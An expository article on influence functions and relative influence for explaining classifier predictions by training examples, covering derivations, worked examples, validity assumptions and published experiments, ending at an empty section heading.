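# Influence functions and relative influence functions as measures of which training examples explain a neural network's prediction

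## Explaining a prediction by pointing to training examples

An influence function estimates how much a single observation affects the outcome of fitting a statistical model to data. To explain a prediction, machine-learning researchers score every training example by its effect on that prediction and show the user the examples with the highest scores. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) proposed relative influence, which divides that score by the example's effect on the whole model. This keeps examples that affect almost every prediction from displacing those that matter specifically to the one being explained. Both measures are used for example-based explanation, which shows examples instead of, say, highlighting pixels or listing features.

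Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cat", and a user asks which training images support that label. The answer might be five photographs. A person can look at five photographs and form an opinion about them, but can't do that with a few million parameters. However, "support" could mean that the label would have been less likely without those five images, or only that they look like the photograph being classified. A method may do well at finding images that support the label in one sense but badly in the other.

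### From a prediction to a ranked list

A classifier is a function that takes an input $x$, here the pixels of an image, and returns a probability for each possible label $y$. The parameters, a long vector of numbers $\theta$, fix what those probabilities are. A training example is an input together with its label, $z = (x, y)$, that served to fit the model; a test example has the same form and is the case whose prediction needs explaining. Training searches for parameters that make the average loss over the training examples small. In classification the usual loss is the cross entropy,

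$$\ell(z; \theta) = -\log p(y \mid x; \theta),$$

the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61, so a confident mistake is very expensive.

The loss gradient of an example, $g$, is the vector of derivatives of that example's loss with respect to the parameters, taken at the trained values $\hat\theta$. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if one parameter increased slightly and the others stayed fixed. The gradients of all the training examples add up to zero at a minimum of the average loss, but most of them can be nonzero, because a small change to the parameters can lower the loss on some images while raising it on others.

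The Hessian, $H$, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In a direction of strong curvature, a short step away from the trained parameters makes the model fit its training data noticeably worse. In a flat direction, a long step barely changes the fit, so a single example can shift the parameters a long way. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters. Even the small handwritten-digit classifier in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017), with 7,840 parameters, has a Hessian with about 61 million entries.

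To turn all this into an explanation one needs a rule for choosing examples. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, state it in a general form. A relevance metric is a function $R(z_{\text{test}}, z_{\text{train}})$ that returns a number for any pair of a test example and a training example, and the explanation is the training example with the highest number:

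$$\bar z = \arg\max_{z_{\text{train}}} R(z_{\text{test}}, z_{\text{train}}).$$

Showing the top five examples instead of the top one makes no real difference, but the choice of $R$ does, and the definition leaves it open. $R$ could be the negative squared distance between the pixels of the two images, which ignores the model. It could be the cosine of the angle between the two images' activations in the last hidden layer, which are the lists of numbers a neural network computes just before its output. Or it could compare the loss gradients of the two examples, as influence and relative influence do. Grad-Dot, the dot product of the two gradients, and Grad-Cos, their cosine, are simpler scores that also compare gradients but leave out the Hessian.

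### Which label the test example carries

Computing a loss gradient requires a label, which a new photograph doesn't have. Hanawa and colleagues use the predicted label, so that $z_{\text{test}} = (x_{\text{test}}, \hat y_{\text{test}})$. This is the usual choice when the aim is to explain what the model did. The true label would give the same scores when the prediction is correct, but could give completely different ones when the prediction is wrong.

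A linear classifier with three classes shows how the sign of Grad-Dot can depend on whether the test loss uses the predicted or the true label. In this classifier, an example's loss gradient is the product of its input and a residual, which is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the label. Suppose the model gives a test image of a dog probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for frog. The residual is $(-0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$ with the predicted label and $(0.7, -0.8, 0.1)$ with the true label. If a training image of a cat has residual $(-0.4, 0.3, 0.1)$, the dot product of the training and test residuals is 0.19 with the predicted label and −0.51 with the true label. Grad-Dot has the same signs if the inputs have a positive dot product, so the same training image counts as support for "cat" and as evidence against "dog".

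Both scores are correct because they measure different things. Using the predicted label helps a user see which training examples support the output, while using the true label helps a developer find the cause of a known error. Koh and Liang demonstrate the second use with a logistic regression trained on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The data contained 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so that three of the remaining four had been, and the new model misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these misclassified children, chosen at random, the four remaining training children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The child who had not been readmitted had a strongly positive influence on the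 correct prediction, and the other three had a strongly negative one.

Using the predicted label instead of the true one would have reversed the ranking. In two-class logistic regression, swapping the test example's label multiplies every influence score by the same negative number, so the three returning children would have ranked first as support for a mistaken prediction. In ordinary use, the true label is often unavailable. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) therefore mentions another option, which is to measure the change in a quantity that depends only on the prediction instead of the change in the test example's loss.

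### Two questions behind one score

The two readings of "support" correspond to two questions that a relevance metric may answer. One is counterfactual: which training examples changed this prediction? Koh and Liang put it as what would happen "if we did not have this training point". Write $\hat\theta_{-i}$ for the parameters that training would have produced without example $i$. The answer is then the difference

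$$\ell(z_{\text{test}}; \hat\theta_{-i}) - \ell(z_{\text{test}}; \hat\theta),$$

which is positive when the loss on the test example rises after the removal, in other words when the example had been helping. Leave-one-out retraining measures this difference directly, by training the model again without the example. For the digit classifier above, with its 55,000 training examples, a full ranking would take 55,000 further training runs. An influence function avoids them by estimating, from the gradients and the Hessian, what happens when an example gains or loses a tiny amount of weight.

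The other question is which training examples the model treats as similar to this one. The answer can be computed from the trained model, without considering a hypothetical training run. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) is unusually careful to separate this question from influence. Its method ranks training data by similarity to an output in the model's internal representation, and the paper explicitly makes no claim about influence, because that would require approximating the effect of retraining.

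The training examples that most influence a prediction can differ from those that most resemble the test input. Koh and Liang trained two classifiers to tell dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each, and chose a test image of a fish that both classified correctly. One classifier was a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, which compares images by their distance in pixel space. For this model, influence and resemblance largely agreed. Images far from the test fish had almost no influence, nearby fish mostly helped the prediction, and nearby dogs mostly harmed it. The other classifier was Inception v3, a deep network, with all layers but the last frozen. For this model, both fish and dogs could be helpful or harmful, and the most helpful training images included some dogs that the network represented very differently from the test fish. An explanation should include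 these dogs if the user asked what changed the prediction, but not if the user asked for similar images, since that user would probably take them for a malfunction.

The reverse also happens. In a logistic regression that separates the digits 1 and 7, Koh and Liang show a training image of a 7 that makes the model less confident about a test image of a 7. The dot product of the raw pixels could not reveal this, because pixel values are never negative, so the score cannot mark a training image with the same label as the test image as harmful. These hand-picked examples show that the answers can differ, but not how often they do. There is also a general reason to expect them to differ. If the training set contains ten near-copies of the test photograph, all ten closely resemble it, but removing any one leaves the other nine, so the prediction hardly changes.

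*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) shows that similarity scores also have an exact counterfactual interpretation, provided one specifies a suitable local update to the model. Conversely, Hanawa and colleagues rewrite influence as a dot product between transformed gradients, which makes it formally a kind of similarity. The algebra alone therefore does not separate causal metrics from those that measure resemblance. I think this damages the distinction less than it may seem to, because the update that gives a similarity score its counterfactual meaning is constructed for that purpose and differs from removing a photograph and retraining. A user who wants to know the effect of removal still needs an estimate of that effect.

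### Where influence functions come from

Statisticians developed influence functions to answer the counterfactual question well before anyone applied them to neural networks. In 1972 Louis Jaeckel introduced the infinitesimal jackknife. The ordinary jackknife recomputes an estimate with each observation left out in turn, while Jaeckel's version changes an observation's weight by a vanishing amount. Frank Hampel's *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) uses what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator to study local robustness, the sensitivity of an estimate to small disturbances in the data. Barshan and colleagues credit Bradley Efron with recognizing in 1982 that the two constructions are identical. The same year, Cook and Weisberg published *Residuals and Influence in Regression*, a book for regression analysts from which Koh and Liang take the formula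 for how fitted parameters respond to extra weight on one observation. The data sets of that period were tiny; an earlier paper by Cook and Weisberg used 24 observations and ten parameters. A separate line of work started from similarity between cases. *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods* (Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues, 1999), intended for use in medicine, used a trained neural network or decision tree as a distance metric to find the training cases most similar to the one being explained. Koh and Liang then applied influence functions to modern image classifiers in 2017, and *Concept Influence* (2026) still describes them as the basis of many methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data.

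Since then the two lines of work have mixed. Researchers often compute influence, a counterfactual quantity, but present the result to users as though it measured resemblance, for example by showing them the training images that explain why a photo was classified as a cat. Barshan and colleagues noticed that users would find many of these images baffling, because the most influential examples are often outliers or mislabelled, and proposed relative influence as a remedy. Hanawa and colleagues went further and judged influence and competing methods by tests of resemblance.

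### Similar, harmful, contrasting and irregular examples

Hanawa and colleagues tested similarity-based explanation, which has the form "this is a cat because similar images were cats". It is appealing because it is easy to follow. They cite a report that users had more confidence in a model's predictions after seeing similar cases than after seeing the features that contributed to the output. Confidence is a doubtful measure of success, since a persuasive picture would also raise confidence in a wrong prediction. The closest case is also not always the best one to show. Cunningham and Nugent (2009) report in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* that simply supplying the nearest neighbour has shortcomings, and they recommend choosing cases for their usefulness as explanations.

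Other example-based explanations serve different purposes. Some identify harmful examples, which make the model do worse. For instance, a training photograph of a cat mislabelled as "dog" can lower the probability of "cat" for similar photographs. Ranking training examples by influence finds these directly, with harmful examples at the negative end and helpful ones at the positive end. The children in the hospital data whose records moved the prediction in the wrong direction are harmful examples.

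A counter-example contrasts the case with one that receives a different label, such as the user's photograph altered just enough for the classifier to answer "dog". The literature often calls these counterfactual explanations, which are easy to confuse with the counterfactual question above. A counter-example changes the input to a fixed model, whereas influence concerns how changing the training set affects the prediction for a fixed input. Irregular examples are training cases that fit the general pattern of the data poorly, such as a hairless cat among a thousand furry ones. They show the limits of the training set but may have no bearing on a particular prediction.

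A metric that works for one purpose can fail for another. Barshan and colleagues point out that high-loss training examples are useful to see when debugging a model but unsatisfying to an end user who asks why the model labeled a photograph "cat".

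## How the influence function scores a training example

Influence functions avoid retraining the model by using a derivative, the rate at which the trained parameters change as one example's weight in the training loss changes. For a model such as logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, a short formula gives this rate exactly. Using the rate to predict the effect of deleting the example is an approximation, because the rate describes only tiny changes in weight.

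### From a change in weight to a change in loss

With $n$ training examples, minimizing the average loss gives each of them the weight $1/n$. Now give example $i$ the weight $1/n + \varepsilon$ and leave the others alone. The parameters that minimize the new objective depend on $\varepsilon$:

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell(z_j; \theta) + \varepsilon\, \ell(z_i; \theta).$$

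Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the trained parameters $\hat\theta$. Setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$ cancels the example's weight and gives $\hat\theta_{-i}$, the parameters from training without it. The remaining examples then have weight $1/n$ instead of $1/(n-1)$, but multiplying an objective by a positive constant doesn't change which parameters minimize it.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

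$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta \ell(z_j; \hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i; \hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

This equation holds for every small $\varepsilon$, and therefore the derivative of its left side with respect to $\varepsilon$ is zero as well. A change in $\varepsilon$ affects the left side in two ways. It scales the gradient of example $i$, which contributes $g_i$, and it moves the parameters at which all the gradients are taken, which contributes the Hessian times the movement. At $\varepsilon = 0$ this leaves

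$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + g_i = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} g_i.$$

Extra weight on an example thus moves the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss on that example. Koh and Liang derive the same expression another way. They approximate the training loss near $\hat\theta$ with a quadratic that has the same slope and curvature, then move to the minimum of the reweighted quadratic, which is a single step of Newton's method.

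The chain rule carries the movement over to the test example. Its loss changes at the rate $-g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g_i$ as example $i$ gains weight. The influence of the training example is this rate with the sign reversed:

$$\mathcal{I}(z_{\text{test}}, z_i) = g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g_i.$$

A positive influence means that more weight on the training example lowers the test loss. To estimate the effect of removal, one assumes that the rate stays constant all the way from $\varepsilon = 0$ to $\varepsilon = -1/n$:

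$$\ell(z_{\text{test}}; \hat\theta_{-i}) - \ell(z_{\text{test}}; \hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g_i.$$

The factor $1/n$ is the same for every training example, so a ranking can ignore it.

Papers use different signs for influence. Koh and Liang define influence as the raw derivative, $-g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g_i$, so helpful examples have negative scores, and they add a minus sign when plotting the predicted effect of a removal. Barshan and colleagues include that minus sign in the definition, which makes helpful examples positive. Hanawa and colleagues get the same sign by defining influence as the rise in test loss when training omits the example. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, also start from removal, and they explain that Koh and Liang's formula has the opposite sign because it differentiates with respect to added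 weight. The sign is only a convention, but anyone who combines one paper's formula with another's code may present the most harmful examples as the most helpful ones.

### A typical example and an outlier

Suppose a model with two parameters is trained on 100 examples. Its Hessian $H$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so the training loss curves four times as sharply in the first parameter as in the second. The test example has the loss gradient $(2, 1)$. Training example A is typical and has a small gradient, while training example B is an outlier that the model fits badly. Multiplying a gradient by $H^{-1}$ divides its first entry by 4 and leaves the second unchanged.

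| | A (typical) | B (outlier) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient $g_i$ | (0.8, 0.3) | (−1, 6) |
| $H^{-1} g_i$ | (0.2, 0.3) | (−0.25, 6) |
| Influence $g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g_i$ | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| Estimated rise in test loss after removal | 0.007 | 0.055 |
| Grad-Dot $g_{\text{test}}^\top g_i$ | 1.9 | 4.0 |

Both examples help the prediction. B would rank first in the explanation, with nearly eight times the influence of A. Relative influence is meant to correct this bias towards outliers. B also scores higher under Grad-Dot, but only by a factor of about two. The ratio is larger for influence because B's gradient lies mostly along the second parameter, where the curvature is low, while most of A's lies along the first.

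The estimate for B is less reliable than the one for A. The formula keeps the Hessian fixed, even though the Hessian is an average over all training examples, including the one being removed. Koh and Liang's derivation drops the term for the change in the Hessian because it only matters at higher orders of $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = -1/100$, dropping this term is harmless for an ordinary example but can make the estimate inaccurate for an outlier.

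Suppose the model is a linear regression with loss $\tfrac12(\theta^\top x - y)^2$, and its predictions for A and B are both too high by 1. The loss gradient of each example then equals its input $x$, and its contribution to the Hessian is $xx^\top/100$. B supplies $6 \times 6/100 = 0.36$ of the total curvature of 1 along the second parameter, so removing B removes both its gradient and more than a third of that curvature. Under the exact leave-one-out formula for linear regression, removing B moves the parameters 1.57 times as far as the influence estimate predicts. For A, the factor is 1.0025. The influence estimate therefore ranks the two examples correctly but understates the difference between their effects.

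### What the inverse Hessian does

At the optimum, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero. Removing example $i$ leaves a gradient of size $g_i/n$, and the parameters move until the curvature of the loss cancels it. With a single parameter, this happens when the curvature $H$ times the displacement equals $g_i/n$, so the displacement is $g_i/(nH)$. In the example above, an entry of 1 in a training gradient shifts the first parameter by 0.0025 and the second by 0.01.

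Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ therefore stretches a gradient along directions in which the training loss is flat and shrinks it along steep ones. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training examples to the removal of this one. Along a flat direction, few other examples keep the parameters from moving.

Suppose a classifier has a parameter that affects the output only for photographs with snow, and only three of its ten thousand training images contain snow. Those three supply all the curvature along this parameter, so removing one of them can shift it a long way. The three images will therefore have high influence on a test photograph with snow. The shift doesn't change the loss on a photograph without snow, because the gradient for this parameter is zero there. A dot product of plain gradients measures how strongly the losses on the test and training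 images depend on the parameter, but doesn't account for how much other training data constrains its value.

The stretching becomes extreme when a direction is almost perfectly flat. If the worked example had a third parameter with curvature 0.001, and both the test gradient and A's gradient had a small entry of 0.1 there, that parameter would add $0.1 \times 0.1/0.001 = 10$ to A's influence, which had been 0.7. It would then account for most of the score, even though it barely affects either loss. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) notes that the Hessian of an overparameterized network, one with more parameters than the data can determine, has several eigenvalues at or near zero, so it has no usable inverse. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to the Hessian. Adding 0.01 to each diagonal entry would reduce the third parameter's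 contribution from 10 to 0.91 and barely change the other two. But the ranking then depends on the amount of damping, which the counterfactual question doesn't determine.

When every eigenvalue of the Hessian is positive, one can split the stretching evenly between the two gradients. The Hessian then has a unique symmetric square root, and

$$\mathcal{I}(z_{\text{test}}, z_i) = \left(H^{-1/2} g_{\text{test}}\right)^\top \left(H^{-1/2} g_i\right).$$

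Sindlinger and colleagues call the vectors $H^{-1/2} g$ whitened gradients. In the two-parameter example, $H^{-1/2}$ halves the first entry of each gradient. The test gradient becomes $(1, 1)$, A's becomes $(0.4, 0.3)$ and B's becomes $(-0.5, 6)$, and the dot products are again 0.7 and 5.5. This form shows that influence is symmetric. Extra weight on a training image lowers the loss on the test image at the same rate as adding the test image to the training set, with a tiny weight, would lower the loss on the training image. The symmetry is not obvious from the counterfactual question, which treats the two examples differently. The form also shows that influence can be large because the whitened gradients point in similar directions or because one of them is long, as B's is.

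### What the derivation assumes

Koh and Liang assume that the training loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, and that $\hat\theta$ minimizes it. Strict convexity means that the loss curves upwards along every line through parameter space, so it has at most one minimum. Without it, there may be no single set of "parameters that training would have produced". In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) make the slightly stronger assumption that the curvature stays above some positive constant, which guarantees that the reweighted problem has exactly one solution for each $\varepsilon$.

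The derivation also needs $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$ to be a differentiable function of $\varepsilon$. The implicit function theorem guarantees this under conditions given in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025): the loss is twice continuously differentiable, its gradient is zero at the starting point, and the Hessian there is invertible. Strict convexity alone does not make the Hessian invertible. For example, $\theta^4$ is strictly convex, but its second derivative at the minimum is zero. If the training loss were $\theta^4$ and one example had gradient $g$ at the minimum, extra weight $\varepsilon$ would move the optimum to about $-(\varepsilon g/4)^{1/3}$. The rate of movement at $\varepsilon = 0$ is infinite, so the influence is undefined. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) therefore sensibly lists a strictly convex loss and a positive-definite Hessian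 as separate requirements.

Logistic regression with a squared penalty on its parameters meets all these conditions, because the penalty adds the same positive amount of curvature in every direction. Neural networks usually don't meet them. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, their loss surfaces often have flat or downward-curving directions, and training rarely runs until the gradient is zero. Bae and colleagues report that influence estimates agree well with retraining for logistic regression but often poorly for neural networks.

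Stopping early is the mildest of these departures, at least near a minimum. Koh and Liang consider parameters at which the average training gradient is some vector $\bar g$ instead of zero. A Newton step after reweighting example $i$ then has two parts. The first, $-H^{-1}\bar g$, is the progress that further training would have made anyway, and it is the same whichever example is reweighted. The second, $-\varepsilon H^{-1} g_i$, is the change given by the influence formula. The formula therefore still captures how training examples differ in their effects, but it no longer predicts the total change from retraining.

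### Reading the formula for logistic regression

For two-class logistic regression the score splits into factors that one can read off separately. Let the labels be $-1$ and $1$, and let the model give label $y$ the probability $\sigma(y\,\theta^\top x)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$. With the sign convention used here, Koh and Liang's formula is

$$\mathcal{I}(z_{\text{test}}, z_i) = y_{\text{test}}\, y_i \cdot \sigma(-y_{\text{test}}\theta^\top x_{\text{test}}) \cdot \sigma(-y_i\theta^\top x_i) \cdot x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} x_i.$$

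The product $y_{\text{test}}\, y_i$ is 1 when the two labels agree and $-1$ when they differ. The next factor is the probability the model gives to the wrong label of the test example. This factor is the same for every training example, so it does not affect the ranking.

The factor $\sigma(-y_i\theta^\top x_i)$ is the model's error on the training example, meaning one minus the probability it gives to the example's label. If the model gives the label of one example a probability of 0.99 and the label of another a probability of 0.1, their factors are 0.01 and 0.9. If the other factors in the two scores were equal in size, the second example would be 90 times as influential as the first.

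What remains is $x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} x_i$, a similarity of inputs in which the inverse Hessian sets the weights. The Hessian itself is

$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \sigma(\theta^\top x_j)\,\sigma(-\theta^\top x_j)\, x_j x_j^\top,$$

plus the curvature of any penalty. Each training example contributes in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to one of the two labels. This is 0.25 for an example on the decision boundary and 0.0099 for one that the model classifies with probability 0.99. Along a direction in which all their inputs extend equally far, it takes about 25 examples of the confident kind to hold the parameters in place as firmly as one undecided example.

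The weighted similarity can be negative even when the plain dot product is positive, and this explains how a training image can harm the prediction for a test image with the same label. Consider images of two pixels whose brightness tends to rise and fall together in the training data, so that

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A test image $(1, 0.2)$ and a training image $(0.2, 1)$ have a dot product of 0.4, but $x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} x_i$ is $-1.2$. Most training images are bright or dark in both pixels at once, so they determine how the model responds to overall brightness but do little to constrain how it responds to the difference between the pixels, which is the flat direction. The two images are opposites in that difference, so giving the training image more weight makes the model respond to the difference in a way that is wrong for the test image.

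Koh and Liang checked how much each factor contributes by leaving factors out. They used a logistic regression that separates the digits 1 and 7, chose an arbitrary test image of a 7, and plotted the full score of every training image against reduced versions of it. Without the training example's own error, many images with a full score close to zero seemed influential. Without the inverse Hessian, every 7 in the training set seemed helpful and every 1 harmful. Without both, the score was proportional to the dot product of the pixels and was far from the full score. Other test images gave similar results. These plots show that the factors affect the score, but checking whether the full score is right requires retraining the model.

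### Comparing predicted and actual removals

Koh and Liang published three such comparisons in 2017. The first used the digit classifier mentioned earlier, a logistic regression with a squared penalty on its parameters, trained on MNIST handwritten digits. They picked a misclassified test image, computed the influence of every training image on its loss, and selected the 500 with the largest scores, positive or negative. They then retrained the model without each of these images, one at a time, and measured the test loss. The actual changes in loss closely matched the predicted ones, and they still matched when a faster estimate of $H^{-1} g_{\text{test}}$, based on random samples of the training data, replaced the exact calculation.

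The second comparison used a small convolutional network, which violates the influence function's assumptions. To limit the computation needed for retraining, Koh and Liang used a tenth of the MNIST training images and a network with 2,616 parameters. The network had not converged after 500,000 iterations, and another 500,000 lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so they added a damping term of 0.01. For the 100 most influential training images, predicted and actual changes in test loss had a correlation of 0.86.

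Koh and Liang's third test used a model whose loss lacks the required derivatives. A linear support vector machine uses the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - s)$, where $s$ is large when the example lies well on the correct side of the boundary. The loss has two straight pieces that meet in a kink at $s = 1$. Its second derivative is zero on both pieces, so only the penalty on the parameters contributes to the Hessian. Influence scores computed from this Hessian greatly overestimated the effect of removing an example. An example near the kink stops contributing to the gradient once the parameters have moved a short distance, and a Hessian without curvature from the data does not capture this change.

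Koh and Liang then kept the trained parameters but computed the scores with a smooth substitute,

$$t \log\left(1 + e^{(1-s)/t}\right),$$

which approaches the hinge loss as $t$ goes to zero. The substitute has a curvature of up to $1/(4t)$ at the kink, or 250 for $t = 0.001$. With this value, the correlation between the predicted changes and the actual changes in the original hinge loss was 0.95 for the 100 most influential training images. With $t = 0.1$ it was 0.91. One can therefore compute influence for a model with kinks by smoothing the loss after training, without training a different model.

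The agreement in these tests is impressive, especially for the convolutional network, but the tests have two limitations. First, all three cover only the training examples with the largest predicted scores, so they can reveal examples that the formula overrates but not highly influential examples that it scores low. Overrated examples are probably the more damaging error in an explanation that shows a user the top five. Second, the convolutional network's test was easier than retraining from scratch, because after each removal Koh and Liang continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps. The starting point makes no difference when the loss is strictly convex, but a network trained from new random parameters can reach a different minimum, and the influence formula describes only the neighbourhood of the old one.

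### Two classifiers of dogs and fish

In the comparison described earlier, Koh and Liang used influence to find out how a support vector machine and an Inception network arrived at the same correct answer for a test image of a fish. They computed the support vector machine's scores with the smoothed hinge loss. The two most helpful training images for the Inception network shared the distinctive features of clownfish with the test image, while the two for the support vector machine matched it only superficially.

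The most puzzling result was that dogs could help the Inception network recognize a fish. In one version of the paper, Koh and Liang ranked a dog fifth among the most helpful training images. The logistic formula helps explain this, because they froze all layers but the last, so training the network amounts to fitting a logistic regression to the frozen layers' features. A dog and a fish have different labels, so $y_{\text{test}}\, y_i$ is $-1$. If the weighted similarity of their features is also negative, the product is positive and the dog helps. Such a dog is the opposite of the test fish in some direction that the other training images constrain little, so learning to call it a dog pushes the model towards calling the test image a fish. This would explain why the network represented the helpful dogs so differently from the test fish.

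### Changing a training example instead of removing it

The same derivation also gives the effect of altering a training example instead of removing it. Moving weight $\varepsilon$ from the original $z$ to an altered version $z'$ changes the parameters at the rate $-H^{-1}(g_{z'} - g_z)$. Moving the full weight of $1/n$ replaces $z$ with $z'$. The alteration need not be small, so the formula also applies to a corrected label or an exchanged word. If the training input consists of continuous numbers such as pixel values, one can also differentiate the test loss with respect to each of them, which shows which parts of the example matter.

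In Koh and Liang's hospital study, four children in the training data caused the model to misclassify a child in the test set. Inspecting the model's parameters had not revealed the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one that marks a patient as a child. When Koh and Liang differentiated the influence of the four children with respect to the features, they found that the child marker accounted for a significant part of it.

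They also used the derivative to attack the classifier of dogs and fish. For a given test image, they repeatedly changed the pixels of a training image slightly in the direction that raises the test loss, retraining the last layer after each change. They kept the changes so small that the image, rounded to the usual 8 bits per colour value, stayed identical to the original. The network had classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction for 335 of those 591, or 57 per cent. Altering two per test image flipped 77 per cent, and altering ten flipped all but one. One altered training image also flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 photographs of Koh's dog at the same time.

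These results are a more practical check on the formula than a correlation, because the predictions flipped in models that were actually retrained. They also fit the two factors of the logistic formula. The training image used to attack the 30 photographs had an unusually large error of its own. It shows both a dog and a fish, and the model gave its label a probability of only 77 per cent, against at least 90 per cent for every other training image. The attack also moved images in directions in which the training data vary little, where the inverse Hessian magnifies small changes. Koh and Liang expect the attack to become harder with more training examples, which would leave fewer such directions.

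## Why influence favours unusual examples, and how relative influence corrects it

In the two-parameter example, the outlier B had nearly eight times the influence of the typical example A. A's whitened gradient $H^{-1/2}g$ is better aligned with the test example's, but B's is twelve times as long. Relative influence divides each score by a measure of this length, so the ranking depends on direction.

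### Length and direction

The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Writing $u = H^{-1/2}g$ for the whitened gradient, we get

$$\mathcal{I}(z_{\text{test}}, z_i) = \|u_{\text{test}}\|\,\|u_i\|\cos(u_{\text{test}}, u_i).$$

The length of the test vector is the same for every training example, so only $\|u_i\|$ and the cosine affect the ranking. The cosine cannot exceed 1, but the lengths within one training set can differ by orders of magnitude. A has length 0.5 and cosine 0.99, while B has length 6.02 and cosine 0.65. Raising A's cosine to 1 would only increase its influence from 0.70 to 0.71.

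Hanawa and colleagues turn this into a sufficient condition for a bad explanation. Let $i$ be a desirable training example for the test case and $j$ an undesirable one. Then $j$ outranks $i$ whenever

$$\|u_i\| < \|u_j\|\cos(u_{\text{test}}, u_j).$$

Multiplying both sides by $\|u_{\text{test}}\|$ shows why. The right side becomes the influence of $j$, and the left side becomes the highest influence that $i$ could have, which it reaches when its vector points in the same direction as the test vector. For vectors as long as those of A and B, the condition holds once B's cosine exceeds 0.083, which allows any angle up to 85 degrees. The condition applies to any score that is a dot product of transformed gradients, including Grad-Dot, for which $u$ is the gradient itself. Hanawa and colleagues saw this effect in their experiments, where ranking by influence selected only the rare training examples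 with extremely long vectors.

Influence can even rank an outlier above an exact copy of the test example. If the test example had the same gradient as A, A's influence on it would be 0.25, while the influence of B, the outlier, would be 1.6.

Length also makes explanations repetitive, because a training example with a very long vector ranks first for every test example whose direction is even slightly favourable. Barshan and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier of points in a plane. One outlier is the most influential training example for every test point in a whole region of the plane, and everywhere else the most influential is one of five other high-loss examples. Relative influence shrinks the outlier's region and divides the rest of the plane among 65 other training examples.

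### Where the length comes from

The squared length of a whitened gradient is $g_i^\top H^{-1} g_i$, the example's self-influence. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a squared penalty on the parameters, shows most clearly what makes it large. Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026), in *TICDA*, write self-influence in this model as

$$h_i\,\|r_i\|^2.$$

$r_i$ is the residual, the difference between the prediction and the label, and $h_i$ is the leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that is high when the input lies in a direction that few other inputs cover. A training example can therefore have a long vector because the model fits it badly, because its input is unusual, or both. The training losses are summed instead of averaged, which divides every influence score by $n$.

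In the linear-regression version of the example, the model's predictions for A and B were both too high by 1, so their residuals are equal and the whole difference in their influence comes from the inputs. A has a leverage of 0.0025 and B has 0.3625. With two parameters, no penalty and 100 training examples, the average leverage is 0.02, so B's is about 18 times the average. Because of this leverage, removing B moves the parameters $1/(1 - 0.3625) \approx 1.57$ times as far as the influence estimate predicts.

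Label errors affect influence through the residual. Suppose a linear classifier with three classes gives a photograph probabilities of 0.98 for cat, 0.01 for dog and 0.01 for frog. With the correct label "cat", the residual is $(-0.02, 0.01, 0.01)$, of length 0.024. With the wrong label "dog", it is $(0.98, -0.99, 0.01)$, of length 1.39. The loss gradient is the product of the residual and the input, so the wrong label makes the gradient 57 times as long. An unusual photograph with a correct label, such as one of a hairless cat, often has a large residual too, and its input also lies in a direction that few other photographs cover.

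This calculation assumes that training on the wrong label barely changed the model's prediction for that example. This is reasonable for a linear classifier with plenty of data, because thousands of ordinary cats keep one mislabelled example from changing the parameters much. But a large network can memorize a wrong label, and once it gives that label a probability close to 1, the residual and the gradient are close to zero. *DiffInf* (2026), which corrects facial attribute labels, relies on the more common case, where mislabelled examples still have large gradients near the end of training and well-fitted examples have small ones.

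How much longer the gradients of wrongly labelled examples are depends on the network. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) compares gradient lengths after training on data with 1 or 5 per cent wrong labels. In networks with batch normalization, which rescales a layer's activations using their mean and variance over a batch of examples, the wrongly labelled examples had much longer gradients than the clean ones. Without batch normalization, the two groups were harder to tell apart. An explanation method that doesn't correct for gradient length may therefore work well on one architecture but return mostly label errors on another.

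### Finding label errors

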